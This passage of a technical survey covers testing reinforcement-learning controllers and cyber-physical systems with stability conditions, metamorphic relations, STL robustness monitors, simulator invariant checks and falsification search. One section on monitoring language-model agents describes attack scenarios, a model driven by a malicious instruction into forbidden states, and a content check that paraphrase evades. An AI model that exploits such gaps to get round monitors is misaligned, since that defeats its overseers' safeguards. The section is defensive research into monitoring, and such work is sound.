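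Stability conditions can detect controllers that push the wrong way, push too weakly or swing more and more widely. They miss faults that don't affect the approach to the target. Even the strictest setting missed 11 of the 56 bugs, presumably because the buggy programs still learned to handle such simple systems. A controller can also lower V at every step while wasting energy or driving through an obstacle. For a real plant, the tester also has to find a suitable V, which may not be the obvious one. In parallel parking, for example, the obvious V is the distance to the space, but that distance grows when a driver correctly starts by pulling forward past the space.

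### Relations between runs

A metamorphic relation specifies how a program's outputs must be related across two or more runs when the inputs are related in a certain way. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates this with a program that computes factorials. If it returns r for n, it should return r × (n + 1) for n + 1. The tester can check this without knowing any factorial, but a program that always returns 0 also passes. Gross and colleagues note that such relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient, and that many of them are too weak to reveal faults.

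For a controller, the simplest relations come from symmetry. In the cart-pole task, the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. If it pushes right when the pole leans 3 degrees to the right, it should push left in the mirror-image state. Checking this can reveal a wrong sign in the code or a lack of training on one side. It misses a controller that makes the same mistake on both sides, such as always pushing away from the lean. The tester also has to exclude the state where the cart is centred, the pole is exactly upright and neither is moving. This state is its own mirror image, so a controller with only two actions can't satisfy the relation there.

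Another relation is that an agent should not do worse on an easier task. Suppose a learned controller lands a spaceship safely with 10 units of fuel but crashes from the same position with 12. If the weight of the fuel is negligible, the actions that worked with 10 units would also have worked with 12, so the crash was avoidable. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the length of plans. If a robot needs 11 actions to put a cup on a table but only 8 to put it on the table upright, the 11-action plan was longer than necessary, because the 8-action plan also puts the cup on the table. The relation can't detect the problem if the robot takes three unnecessary actions on both tasks.

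Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MDPMORPH*, tested nine general relations that don't depend on the task:

- After a tiny change in the starting state, the first action should be nearly the same. (This makes three relations, because the change can be random noise, a constant shift or a scaling.)
- After a tiny change in the starting state, the last part of the run should be nearly the same. (This makes three more.)
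- From the same start, a longer run should earn more reward than a shorter one, by at least some threshold.
- Two runs from the same start should go through similar states.
- Two runs from the same start should earn similar rewards.

Runs from the same start can differ because Li and colleagues added random disturbances to the simulator in two of their three tasks. The thresholds for "similar" depend on the task, so their program learns them. It starts each threshold at zero and raises it whenever the original controller violates the relation, until the original passes every test. Because this assumes that the original is correct, Li and colleagues restrict the learned thresholds to regression testing, in which testers compare later versions of a controller with the present one.

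To measure how well the relations detect faults, Li and colleagues made 80 damaged copies, or mutants, of a trained controller for each task, using changes such as adding noise to the network's weights, swapping neurons or switching off a layer. They tested each relation on 100 pairs of runs per mutant and counted the mutant as detected if any pair violated the relation. On average, a relation detected 73% of the mutants for cart-pole, 93% for a lunar lander and 87% for a two-legged walker, with an overall mean of 84%. The relation about similar rewards was the most reliable, averaging 96% or 97% on all three tasks. The relation about the end of the run after a scaled start detected every lander mutant but only 54% of the cart-pole mutants. Every mutant violated at least one of the nine relations.

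These rates are probably higher than a tester could expect for natural faults, because most of the mutants were badly damaged. The original controllers completed 95%, 96% and 90% of their tasks, while the mutants averaged 7%, 42% and 21%. A tester who only counted completed tasks would have noticed most of the mutants. The relations also caught the nine mutants, out of 240, that such a count would have missed because they completed at least as many tasks as the original. But the originals failed 4% to 10% of their tasks without violating any of the relations.

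### Rules on the controller's internal estimates

Some controllers plan ahead, using a learned model to predict the result of each possible action and a learned value function to estimate how good each predicted state is. A tester who can't say which action is right may still recognise an impossible prediction. If a planning thermostat predicts that the room will be colder in ten minutes with the heater on than with it off, its model is wrong, whichever action it then chooses.

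*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapts CHECKLIST, a method for testing language software, to search for predictions that should never or very rarely occur. The tester writes query rules that retrieve all such predictions from a database. A static rule concerns a single predicted state, and a transition rule compares a state with the state predicted to follow it. A symmetry rule compares the predictions for a situation with those for its mirror image.

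Lam and colleagues tried the method on an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which players buy buildings that produce troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against several other learned agents. They examined one game that it lost, in which it made 103,520 predictions about how the game would continue. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, one of the enemy's bases regained more than 5 points of health, although bases can't regain health. In 663 predicted states, the agent had troops called immortals without any building that could produce them, and 611 of these states came from its last decision before it lost. The agent rarely bought immortals, so the developers suspected that it had too little experience with them. For a cheaper type of troops that it bought more often, there were only two violations of the same rule.

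Such rules can detect faults in the model before they cause a bad decision, and can show developers where more training is needed. But an impossible prediction may be harmless, for instance if it concerns an action the agent would have rejected anyway. The counts from the lost game don't establish that these errors caused the loss. The rules also miss predictions that are possible but wrong. If a planning thermostat's model predicts that the heater will add 1 degree when it actually adds 3, the prediction passes the rule about the heater, but the thermostat will heat far too early.

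The method also requires predictions that people can read. Lam and colleagues exclude agents such as MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with internal representations nobody can interpret. A network that maps observations directly to actions makes no predictions to check.

Writing correct rules takes only a little knowledge of the domain. In a two-hour session that began with a half-hour tutorial, seven graduate students who had never seen the game wrote 126 rules. Of these, 98 followed from the game's own rules and 12 described things that are usually true. The remaining 16 were mistaken, so about one rule in eight would have produced meaningless violations.

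### Properties of the learning algorithm's code

A controller may also be bad because the program that trained it has a bug. Such bugs are easy to overlook, since training usually continues and produces a somewhat worse controller. SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table Q that estimates the long-term reward of each action a in each state s. After every step it updates one entry:

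Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the old entry is 5, the reward is 2, the next entry is 10, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new entry should be 5 + 0.1 × (2 + 9 − 5) = 5.6. If the programmer forgot γ, it would be 5.7. The program wouldn't crash, and nobody would notice the difference by watching the controller.

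Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, look for such bugs with property-based testing, in which a tool generates random inputs and checks a condition on each. To check updates, they wrote a separate program that computes the correct result from a formal description of the algorithm. Ghaffari (2024), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, gives examples of the other properties. Some apply to any learning problem, such as the requirement that every simulator state correspond to one the learning algorithm can observe. Others are specific to one problem, such as the requirement that braking never move a car backwards in a task where it has to brake before an obstacle. The usual formula for constant deceleration violates this at low speeds. At a speed of 1, a deceleration of 10 and a time step of 1, it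 changes the car's position by 1 − 5 = −4. The simulator therefore has to stop the car when its speed reaches zero.

Properties of random choices need a statistical test. Many algorithms are "ε-greedy", which means they usually take the action with the highest estimate but with probability ε pick any action at random. With seven actions and ε = 0.1, they should take an action other than the one with the highest estimate about 8.6% of the time (0.1 × 6/7). The test samples many choices and checks that the plausible range for the true rate is narrow and includes this figure.

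Varshosaz and colleagues evaluated their tests by planting random faults in the code of eight learning problems. The tests detected at least 90% of the faults in six of the problems, 77% in a problem where a car has to climb a hill, and 73% in a pumping problem. Ghaffari explains that the tests often missed faults because the random inputs rarely included extreme values. Generic tests, which a programmer can reuse for new problems without changes, detected almost half of all faults.

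These tests check the simulator and the learning algorithm, so they don't show whether the resulting controller performs well. Correct code can still produce a bad controller if the reward encourages the wrong behaviour or training ends too early. The tests cover algorithms that store their estimates in tables. Ghaffari expects the approach to carry over to neural networks, but the study did not test this.

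Simple properties can reveal mistakes that good simulation results hide. Ghaffari describes a published collision-avoidance method for drones that worked well in simulation. The drones could turn by at most 30 degrees at a time, but the method produced commands to turn by 180. Checking the property that no command exceeds 30 degrees would have exposed this immediately.

### Why a breach is evidence of a fault but not proof

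If a relation is necessary for correctness, as in Gross and colleagues' definition, a single violation proves that the program is incorrect. The factorial relation is necessary in this sense. For a learning controller, most indirect conditions are only expectations about what good controllers usually do. For example, Li and colleagues' relation for controllers with a fixed set of actions requires the first action to stay the same when the starting state changes by up to 0.02. The "on below 20" thermostat is correct but violates this relation, because it switches the heater on at 19.99 degrees and off at 20.01. Any other controller that switches at a threshold would violate it too.

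A real fault may not matter for the guarantee. Li and colleagues mention a car whose steering changes drastically after a slight change in its starting position, but the car then corrects itself and completes its task. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the guarantee is supposed to cover.

Alarms are also less reliable when faults are rare. At the strictest setting of Zhang and colleagues' oracle, 45 of 60 alarms were correct, but half of the programs in the study had bugs. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 programs had bugs and the oracle's error rates stayed the same. It would flag about 80 buggy programs and 241 correct ones, so three in four alarms would be false. A tester can roughly estimate how often a condition raises false alarms by first trying it on controllers of the same type that already work well. In that study, this would have exposed the problem with TD3.

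After a violation, the tester should replay the run and check whether the condition was reasonable in that situation. If it was, the tester should continue the run and look for actual harm, such as a crash or a missed deadline. Some violations need less investigation. For example, if the training code computes 5.7 where the definition gives 5.6, either that code or the checking program is wrong.

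### Matching the condition to the guarantee

Stability conditions are suitable when a system must settle, such as a drone that must return to a hover after a gust of wind. The tester needs a suitable function V and a tolerance around the target within which V may rise.

Metamorphic relations work well for testing guarantees about consistency, for example that a car steers equally well to the left and to the right, or that a small sensor error has only a small effect. For sensor errors, the size of the change should come from the sensor's specification, and the permitted effect should come from what the plant can tolerate. Thresholds learned from the current controller are appropriate only for checking whether a new version behaves differently. The tests can be slow to run. One set of Li and colleagues' tests took two minutes for cart-pole but about nine hours for the walker.

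Rules about a controller's internal estimates are useful when people rely on its predictions as well as its actions. For example, an operator might decide whether to intervene based on where the controller predicts a vehicle will be in ten seconds.

Property-based tests of the code make sense for every project that trains its own controllers, especially one that retrains them often. They should come first, because a bug in the simulator can invalidate every later test.

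If the guarantee is a hard limit, such as never hitting a pedestrian, the tester should write it as a direct formula even if nobody can say how the car ought to drive. A car could satisfy every indirect condition in this section and still hit someone.

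## Building the monitor and checking that it works

Every test verdict depends on the monitor, and a broken monitor is easy to overlook. One that never raises an alarm produces the same output as a working monitor attached to a perfect controller. Engineers therefore test the monitor and the simulator that supplies its data, as well as the controller.

### How a monitor computes the robustness value

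Most monitors for STL return a robustness value instead of a pass or fail. The value is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin. A value of exactly zero is inconclusive. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) gives the example of a signal that must never exceed 1.1. One controller's signal peaks 0.048 below the limit, so the value is +0.048. Another overshoots by 0.198, so the value is −0.198.

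The monitor builds the value up from the parts of the formula:

- For x ≥ c, the value is x − c. For x ≤ c, it is c − x. (Strict comparisons get the same values.)
- For "not φ", it is the value of φ with the sign reversed.
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two values. For "φ or ψ", it is the larger.
- For φ → ψ, which means "not φ, or ψ", it is the larger of ψ's value and φ's value with the sign reversed.
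- For "always φ", it is the minimum of φ's value over the time window. For "eventually φ", it is the maximum.

Suppose a cruise controller has to slow down when it gets close to the car ahead. Whenever the distance D falls below 60 metres during the first 3 seconds, the car's speed v must be below 25 m/s at some point in the following 2 seconds:

G[0, 3 s] (D < 60 → F[0, 2 s] (v < 25)).

The table evaluates this on a run with one sample per second.

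| Time (s) | D (m) | v (m/s) | D < 60 | v < 25 | F[0, 2 s] (v < 25) | Whole implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 30 | −6 | −5 | −4 | 6 |
| 1 | 62 | 30 | −2 | −5 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 58 | 29 | 2 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 55 | 27 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 53 | 24 | 7 | 1 | – | – |
| 5 | 52 | 22 | 8 | 3 | – | – |

At 2 seconds, the distance is 2 metres under the threshold, so the response must follow. The values of "v < 25" at 2, 3 and 4 seconds are −4, −2 and 1, with a maximum of 1. The value of the implication is the larger of −2 and 1, which is 1. "Always" then takes the minimum of 6, 2, 1 and 3, so the run passes with a value of 1. If the car had braked one second later, its speed at 4 seconds would have been 27 and the value would have been −2.

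The last column mixes metres with metres per second. Khandait and colleagues describe how, when scales differ, a signal with large numbers, such as engine speed, can mask one with small numbers, such as car speed. Dividing each margin by a typical size for its signal reduces this problem. The problem matters mainly when a search program uses the value to look for violations.

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) describes a standard algorithm that fills in such a table from the last sample backwards, so that every cell depends only on cells already filled. If a time window contains no samples, "eventually" gets a value of minus infinity and "always" gets plus infinity. A simulation that crashes early could therefore pass an "always" condition whose time window it never reached, so the monitor should first check that the run is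 long enough for the whole formula.

Engineers can do all this with existing tools. RTAMT, the library that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe, has a Python interface and works with Simulink and with ROS, a common framework for robot software. It can evaluate a finished recording or a run in progress, though during a run it delays each result until the time window has closed. For example, to check that a grant follows every request within 5 seconds, it checks whether a request made 5 seconds ago has been granted since. Breach is an older toolbox that also computes robustness values. Among the programs in the 2026 falsification competition, Ψ-TaLiRo uses RTAMT, while FlexiFal and ForeSee use Breach.

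### What can happen between samples

A simulator records signals only at separate moments, so the monitor can miss a car coming too close between two samples. The lowest sampled margin is never below the true minimum, so sampling can overstate how well the car meets an "always" requirement. It can understate how well the car meets an "eventually" requirement, because the highest sampled value is never above the true maximum.

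If the margin can change only at a limited rate, engineers can calculate how much they might have missed. The earlier cruise-control formula requires D ≥ 10 + 1.4v, so the margin is m = D − 10 − 1.4v. Suppose the two cars' speeds never differ by more than 10 m/s and the controlled car never accelerates or brakes at more than 3 m/s². Then D changes at no more than 10 m/s and 1.4v at no more than 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 m/s, so m changes at no more than L = 14.2 m/s.

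Let the monitor sample every h seconds, including the first and last moment of the window. Any moment t is then at most h/2 from the nearest sample, at time s. Between s and t the margin can fall by at most L times the elapsed time, so

m(t) ≥ m(s) − L·|t − s| ≥ (lowest sampled margin) − L·h/2.

With L = 14.2 and h = 0.1 seconds, the correction is 14.2 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.71 metres. A sampled margin of at least 0.71 therefore ensures that the condition holds at every moment. If the sampled minimum is only 0.5, the margin could fall to −0.21 between samples. Sampling every 0.01 seconds, the step that Khandait and colleagues list for their simulation models, reduces the correction to 0.071.

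L has to come from the physics of the plant or from a stated assumption. The largest change between neighbouring samples is not a safe substitute, because a signal that dips and recovers between two samples may show no change.

The correction doesn't grow for nested formulas. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) includes a lemma that the minima of two signals differ by no more than the largest gap between the signals at any moment, and likewise for the maxima. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) uses this kind of argument to show that any limit on the comparisons' sensitivity to changes in the signals also applies to the whole formula. If every comparison is off by at most 0.71, so is the final value. This assumes that all time windows start and end at sampling times, since otherwise the monitor may also leave out part of a window.

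A "dense-time" monitor, which allows events at any real-valued time, still needs the correction. RTAMT's dense-time mode assumes that each signal keeps its value until the next sample, so it also misses dips between samples.

### Two disagreements in the 2026 competition

In the falsification competition, Khandait and colleagues checked the submitted violations with a separate validator program. It tested whether the inputs were in the permitted range, the verdict was correct, and the robustness value agreed with the verdict. Two of the disagreements it found show how verdicts can be wrong.

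One concerned FalCAuN, a search program that divides time into steps before evaluating a formula. In a problem with five cars driving in a line, it used steps of 5 seconds. One requirement was

G[0, 65] F[0, 30] G[0, 5] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 8),

where y₄ and y₅ are the positions of two of the cars. At any time in the first 65 seconds, a 5-second stretch with these cars at least 8 units apart must begin within the next 30 seconds. In discretised time, such a stretch can start only at a step. FalCAuN can therefore miss a stretch that lasts from 2 to 7 seconds, and report a violation that did not happen. FalCAuN can take account of the highest and lowest values between steps, but this prevents errors only if the temporal operators are not nested. The validator did not confirm FalCAuN's results for this requirement. Khandait and colleagues attribute some of FalCAuN's unconfirmed results to discretised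 time, and single out formulas with "eventually".

The other disagreement came from rounding. In one of the fuel-control problems, the throttle angle had to be below 61.2 degrees. A search program called ARIsTEO found violations with angles just under that limit. The competition limited the number of digits in the results files to keep them small, so the export rounded some of these angles to exactly 61.2, and the validator rejected those inputs as forbidden. Khandait and colleagues concluded that both programs' results were correct for the numbers each had used. Saving the inputs at full precision avoids the problem but makes the files larger.

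### Vacuous passes and how to count them

A run can pass the response formula without testing the response. If the distance to the car ahead never falls below 90 metres, the condition D < 60 is always false by at least 30 metres, so the robustness value is at least 30. This vacuous pass scores far higher than the run in the table, where the car got close and braked correctly.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple way to find such runs. The tester writes a second formula stating that the trigger never happens, here G[0, 3 s] (D ≥ 60), and evaluates it on every run. A run that satisfies it is vacuous. The second formula must cover exactly the period in which the trigger can affect the verdict. A distance that first drops below 60 metres at 4 seconds doesn't count, because the original formula only covers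 triggers in the first 3 seconds. For a trigger inside G[4, 6] nested in G[1, 2], the period is from 5 to 8 seconds.

RTAMT offers another approach, in which the tester declares which signals are inputs and which are outputs. Its "output robustness" treats the inputs as fixed and measures only the margin of the outputs. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' example, whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within 5 time units. If the request peaks at 2, the ordinary robustness is +1 but the output robustness is infinite, which shows that the pass is vacuous. Output robustness also helps explain failures. In one failing run it is −2 because the grant was 2 short, whereas the ordinary value is −1 because weakening the request by 1 would have avoided the violation.

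For each formula, testers should report how many runs triggered it as well as how many passed. If 1,000 runs pass but the distance falls below 60 metres in the first 3 seconds of only 12, the evidence about braking comes from those 12 runs. It also makes sense to count each trigger once, when it begins. If the distance stays below 60 metres for 2 seconds and the monitor samples every 0.1 seconds, the trigger is true in about 20 samples, but they all belong to one event. When the count is low, starting the cars closer together will help more than repeating the same kind of run.

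### Seeding faulty policies to test the monitor

A monitor may read the wrong signal, use the wrong unit or have a reversed sign. To find such mistakes, engineers can replace the controller with one known to be faulty and check that the monitor raises an alarm. This tests the entire path from the simulator's log to the verdict.

The best faulty policies are those whose correct verdict the engineer can calculate in advance. One example is the earlier controller that ignores the car ahead and holds 30.2 m/s. From the worst starting position, it violates D ≥ 10 + 1.4v after about 6.6 seconds. A monitor with a 7-second window should therefore return a negative value, with the first negative sample at about that time, while one with a 5-second window should return a margin of about 15 metres. If the monitor mistakenly read the speed in kilometres per hour, it would require a distance of 162 metres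 and raise an alarm at the start. This faulty monitor would pass a test that checked only for an alarm, so the tester should also check when the alarm comes and include runs that ought to pass.

Further tests can use subtler faults, such as a controller that brakes one second late, brakes half as hard or receives two sensor readings in the wrong order. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) derived their seeded faults from a survey of real faults in reinforcement learning projects. They used these faults to judge programs that generate test scenarios, and found that the faults distinguished strong generators from weak ones. Faults from real projects usefully supplement an engineer's own list, which tends to omit mistakes the engineer hasn't thought of.

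A faulty policy can pass even if the monitor works. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that testing agents in modified environments revealed faults that did not appear in their training environments. The number of faults detected also depended on how detection was defined, such as whether testers compared a ratio or the distribution of rewards. Detection is simpler to define for a monitor, which either returns a negative value or doesn't. If a faulty policy produces no negative value, the engineer can feed the monitor a hand-written run with an obvious violation at a known time. If the monitor misses that violation too, the fault is in the monitor or its formula. Otherwise, the engineer should check whether the signals reach the monitor correctly and whether the faulty policy ever broke the condition.

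### Checking the simulator against physical laws

A correct monitor is of little use if the simulator has the wrong physics. Training may not reveal the error, since a controller can learn to perform well in a slightly wrong simulation. Engineers can look for such errors by checking laws that must hold whatever the controller does. For example, when the thermostat's heater is off, the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures should shrink by 10% from one reading to the next. If it is 0 degrees outside and the room cools from 20 degrees to 18.4 instead of 18, the simulator is wrong. The size of the error suggests that the simulator is using a heat loss of 8% per step instead of 10%.

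*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) develops a systematic version of this check. Its laws are polynomials in the recorded quantities. Some must equal zero in every state, such as cos²θ + sin²θ − 1 for any angle θ. Others must stay constant during a run, such as the energy of a pendulum without friction or a motor.

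The method has two stages, screening and attribution. Screening measures how far the suspect simulator departs from each law, compares this with the normal variation in a trusted reference, and reports which laws are broken. Attribution estimates from the runs which law the suspect simulator follows, then changes one physical constant at a time, such as a mass or a length, to see whether that explains the difference. Attribution can also show that the simulator is consistent with its specification, or that no single constant explains the fault.

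Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested this on their own versions of Acrobot, a pendulum with two links, and Reacher, a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. They chose 15 faults in advance. Seven were wrong constants, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0. Two were structural errors, such as a missing term in the equations of motion, two were numerical errors, and four were errors in the observations, such as two values in the wrong order. Two simulators without faults served as controls.

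Without measurement noise, screening detected all 15 faults, identified the broken laws correctly each time and raised no false alarms. Attribution found the responsible constant in all seven cases where there was one. With slight noise (standard deviation 0.001), screening still detected 12 of the 15 faults, but attribution succeeded in only two of the seven cases. Attribution is therefore suitable for simulators, whose data are nearly exact, but not for recordings from real machines.

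A simpler test, which starts the two simulators from identical conditions and compares their outputs, was better at detection alone. It found all 15 faults with and without noise, but it couldn't tell which law was broken. A standard statistical test applied to the measured deviations from each law correctly identified the broken laws for 14 of the 15 faults. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a good list of physical laws. An engineer could get much of it by listing the laws and checking them with ordinary statistics.

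Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also compared 350 pairs of released versions of widely used simulators, covering 11 tasks. They found no evidence that the physics had changed between versions, but they did find three properties that matter to testers:

- In Reacher, the joint angles and the fingertip position come from slightly different points within a simulation step. The mismatch is only about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and one additional function call removes it.
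- Acrobot's standard time step of 0.2 seconds is so coarse that the energy drifts more than it would from a 30% error in a physical constant. With a step of 0.05 seconds, screening could identify errors of 0.1%.
- In a chaotic double pendulum, rounding differences of about 10⁻¹⁶ grow tenfold every 32 steps. After enough steps, two versions with identical physics look completely different, so testers should compare them at the first step.

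The method must start from a trusted set of laws, and it doesn't cover walking robots, whose feet repeatedly hit the ground. It also checks only whether a simulator follows its specification, and that specification may differ from the real world.

### Monitoring agents built on language models

Some agents act by calling software tools instead of moving motors. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) monitor simulated agents in which a language model chooses the tool calls. Their main example is an agent that plans the evacuation of military casualties. It selects landing sites, requests clearances and manages medical records.

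The monitor records a single stream of tool calls, tool results, observations and user messages. Each event includes the time, who acted, which tool was involved, what information it received, and labels describing the content. One call can change several facts at once, and the recorder has to give all of them the same timestamp. If it gave them successive timestamps, the monitor's time windows would no longer match the real ones, and no error message would appear.

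The monitor then checks three kinds of condition. Spatial conditions restrict where aircraft may land and where records may travel. Temporal conditions cover order and deadlines, such as obtaining clearance before launch. Text conditions cover the content of documents, such as whether a cargo description mentions ammunition. Some violations can't be detected from any single call. In the paper's example, an aircraft with a protective medical marking carries ammunition across the front line. The marking, the cargo and the crossing can each be lawful on their own.

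Kekatos and colleagues give two reasons for doing this work in simulation before anyone deploys the agent. The monitor reads only the event stream, so its conditions stay the same when a live planner replaces the simulated one. Simulation also lets the monitor apply a proposed action to a copy of the world, examine the result, and undo the action if it would break a condition.

In nine designed attack scenarios per military task, 78% of the attacks succeeded when the monitor used any one kind of condition, and 33% succeeded when it used the best pair. When it used all three and also blocked suspected violations, no attack succeeded, and it blocked none of the nine harmless scenarios. With only nine attack scenarios, however, the 95% interval for the attack success rate reaches 29.9%. The monitor also missed no attacks in 400 random variations per task, but these varied the same basic attacks,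 which Kekatos and colleagues had designed themselves.

They also tested how much blocking interferes with missions. In 400 simulated missions, a planner that did not know the rules on sharing records broke those rules 77% of the time without the monitor and never with it. With the monitor, the share of missions that delivered the casualty's record fell from 100% to 85%, because in the other 15% the planner could not reach a permitted facility. In a much smaller experiment, an actual language model that had received a malicious instruction reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 missions without the monitor and in none of 12 with it.

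Kekatos and colleagues tested the monitor by running its temporal conditions through MonPoly, an independent monitoring program. Both programs reported violations at the same six of 32 points in time. Two of the six temporal formulas never raised an alarm because no scenario omitted a clearance or a launch authority, so for those two the comparison shows only that neither program raised a false alarm. The random variations revealed a mistake that the designed scenarios had missed and that made the monitor block all 33 harmless missions of one type. Another check showed that some tools could produce a restricted effect without the monitor checking the relevant condition. The test suite now tries every tool that can place a record and requires the monitor to block a forbidden placement. The text check remains weak because it looks for a fixed list of words, which a paraphrase can avoid.

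## Searching for a run that breaks the invariant

Falsification is the deliberate search for a run that breaks the invariant. When it succeeds, it gives engineers something concrete to fix. Search programs differ mainly in how they choose what to simulate next. For some requirements, one program finds a violation in its first run while another finds none in 1,500.

### The search loop

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the search with the automatic gearbox from the falsification competition. The car's speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds.

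1. The tester describes the input with a few numbers. A driver can move the pedals in infinitely many ways, so the tester uses seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds, and the program interpolates between them. Each test is then a list of ten numbers.
2. The simulator runs the car with this input.
3. The monitor computes the robustness value, here 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
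4. The search program looks at the values so far and proposes the next ten numbers.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the robustness value is negative or the simulation budget runs out. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' example, full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6, so the value is about +0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, which violates the invariant and gives a value of about −0.2. A monitor that returned only "pass" for the first input would not have shown how close it came to a violation.

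For a learning controller, the numbers often describe its surroundings. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 numbers for a two-legged robot on rough ground and 66 for a driving scene, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

The choice of numbers limits what the search can find. With three brake values spread over 50 seconds, no search program can produce two quick taps on the brake, even if that would break the requirement. More values make such inputs possible but enlarge the space to search.

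### Choosing the next input

In the 2026 competition, each search program had ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Khandait and colleagues report how many trials found a violation and how many simulations the successful trials needed on average. The methods differ clearly on the gearbox's speed requirement. The results below are for that requirement, with pedal positions that change at most every 5 seconds.

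Random sampling does not use the robustness values and draws each input independently. If a share p of all inputs violates the formula, the chance of finding at least one violation in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the car exceeds 120 only if four throttle settings are all in the top tenth of their range. Then p is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and 1,500 runs have only a 14% chance of finding a violation. In the competition, random sampling found no violation of this requirement in any of the ten trials. But it needs almost no setup and works well when violations are common. For a limit on the same car's engine speed, it found a violation after 19 runs on average.

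Optimisers search for inputs that lower the robustness value from one run to the next. Simulated annealing changes the current input a little and usually keeps the change if the value falls. CMA-ES draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution towards the best of them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the earlier values and tests an input where the predicted value is low or very uncertain. ForeSee, which combines CMA-ES with a search over the parts of the formula, found an input that broke the speed requirement in eight of ten trials, after 473 runs on average. Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser succeeded in five, although it had to share its 1,500 runs among all ten gearbox requirements. ATheNA's simulated annealing failed every time, even though its users had added a score that favoured high throttle and little braking.

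Optimisation works best when the robustness value changes gradually with the input. Some of the gearbox requirements concern the selected gear, which is a whole number, so many inputs produce the same robustness value. This gives an optimiser no information about which direction to search.

If each simulation takes hours, the search program can use a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator that it fits to a few real runs. The program looks for violations in the surrogate, checks each one in the real simulator, and refits the surrogate if the violation doesn't occur there. ARIsTEO's surrogate is an equation that predicts the next output from past inputs and outputs, and FlexiFal's is a decision tree. FReaK, which competed in 2025 but not in 2026, learns a linear model and calculates which of the model's possible runs comes closest to a violation. For a steam condenser with a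 neural controller, it found violations in all ten trials, after 45 runs on average. None of the programs that tried the condenser in 2026 found any, so an engineer who had only those results might easily have concluded that the controller was safe.

A trained adversary is a second learning agent that chooses the disturbances and is rewarded for causing a violation. It chooses them during the run, so it can react to what the controller does. CRLFal rewards its adversary at each step for how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. With a limit of 100 simulations per trial, the adversary violated the speed requirement in all ten trials, after 31 simulations on average. It also violated the nested requirement for five cars in a line in eight of ten trials, while random sampling never did.

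Fuzzers come from ordinary software testing. A fuzzer typically keeps a pool of inputs, makes a small change to one, runs the new input, and adds it to the pool if the result looks promising, which may mean a low reward or unfamiliar behaviour, depending on the fuzzer. Fuzzing is useful for collecting many different failures, whereas the competition's programs generally stop at the first.

Finally, a language model can propose inputs after reading the requirement and the names of the signals. GLLMPro, new to the competition in 2026, sends GPT-5 the requirement, the permitted inputs and the robustness values so far. It broke the speed requirement in the first simulation of every trial. Anyone who knows what "throttle" and "brake" mean could have done the same, but the numerical methods don't use the meanings of the signal names.

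### The levitating magnet

The settling requirement applies to the magnet with a neural-network controller. Whenever the magnet is off target, it must within 2 seconds begin a full second on target. "On target" means within 0.005 + β × Ref of the requested position Ref, which lies between 1 and 3. The standard β is 0.03. A second version uses 0.04, which widens the tolerance at a requested position of 2 from 0.065 to 0.085.

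Widening the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.04 can remove violations but cannot add any. Every run that violates the invariant at 0.04 also violates it at 0.03, because a magnet outside the wide band is also outside the narrow one, and a magnet that spends a full second inside the narrow band also spends that second inside the wide one.

The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials. In the free format, the requested position can jump every 3 seconds. In the fixed format, it takes three constant values over the 40 seconds.

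| Search program | Free, 0.03 | Free, 0.04 | Fixed, 0.03 | Fixed, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | no result | 10 (277.2) | no result |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 9 (326.1) | 10 (126.6) | 5 (808.8) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (366.9) | 0 | 10 (75.9) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 0 | 10 (52.9) | 1 (305.0) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 0 | 10 (129.2) | 4 (357.8) |
| GLLMPro | not entered | not entered | 10 (158.2) | 10 (170.1) |

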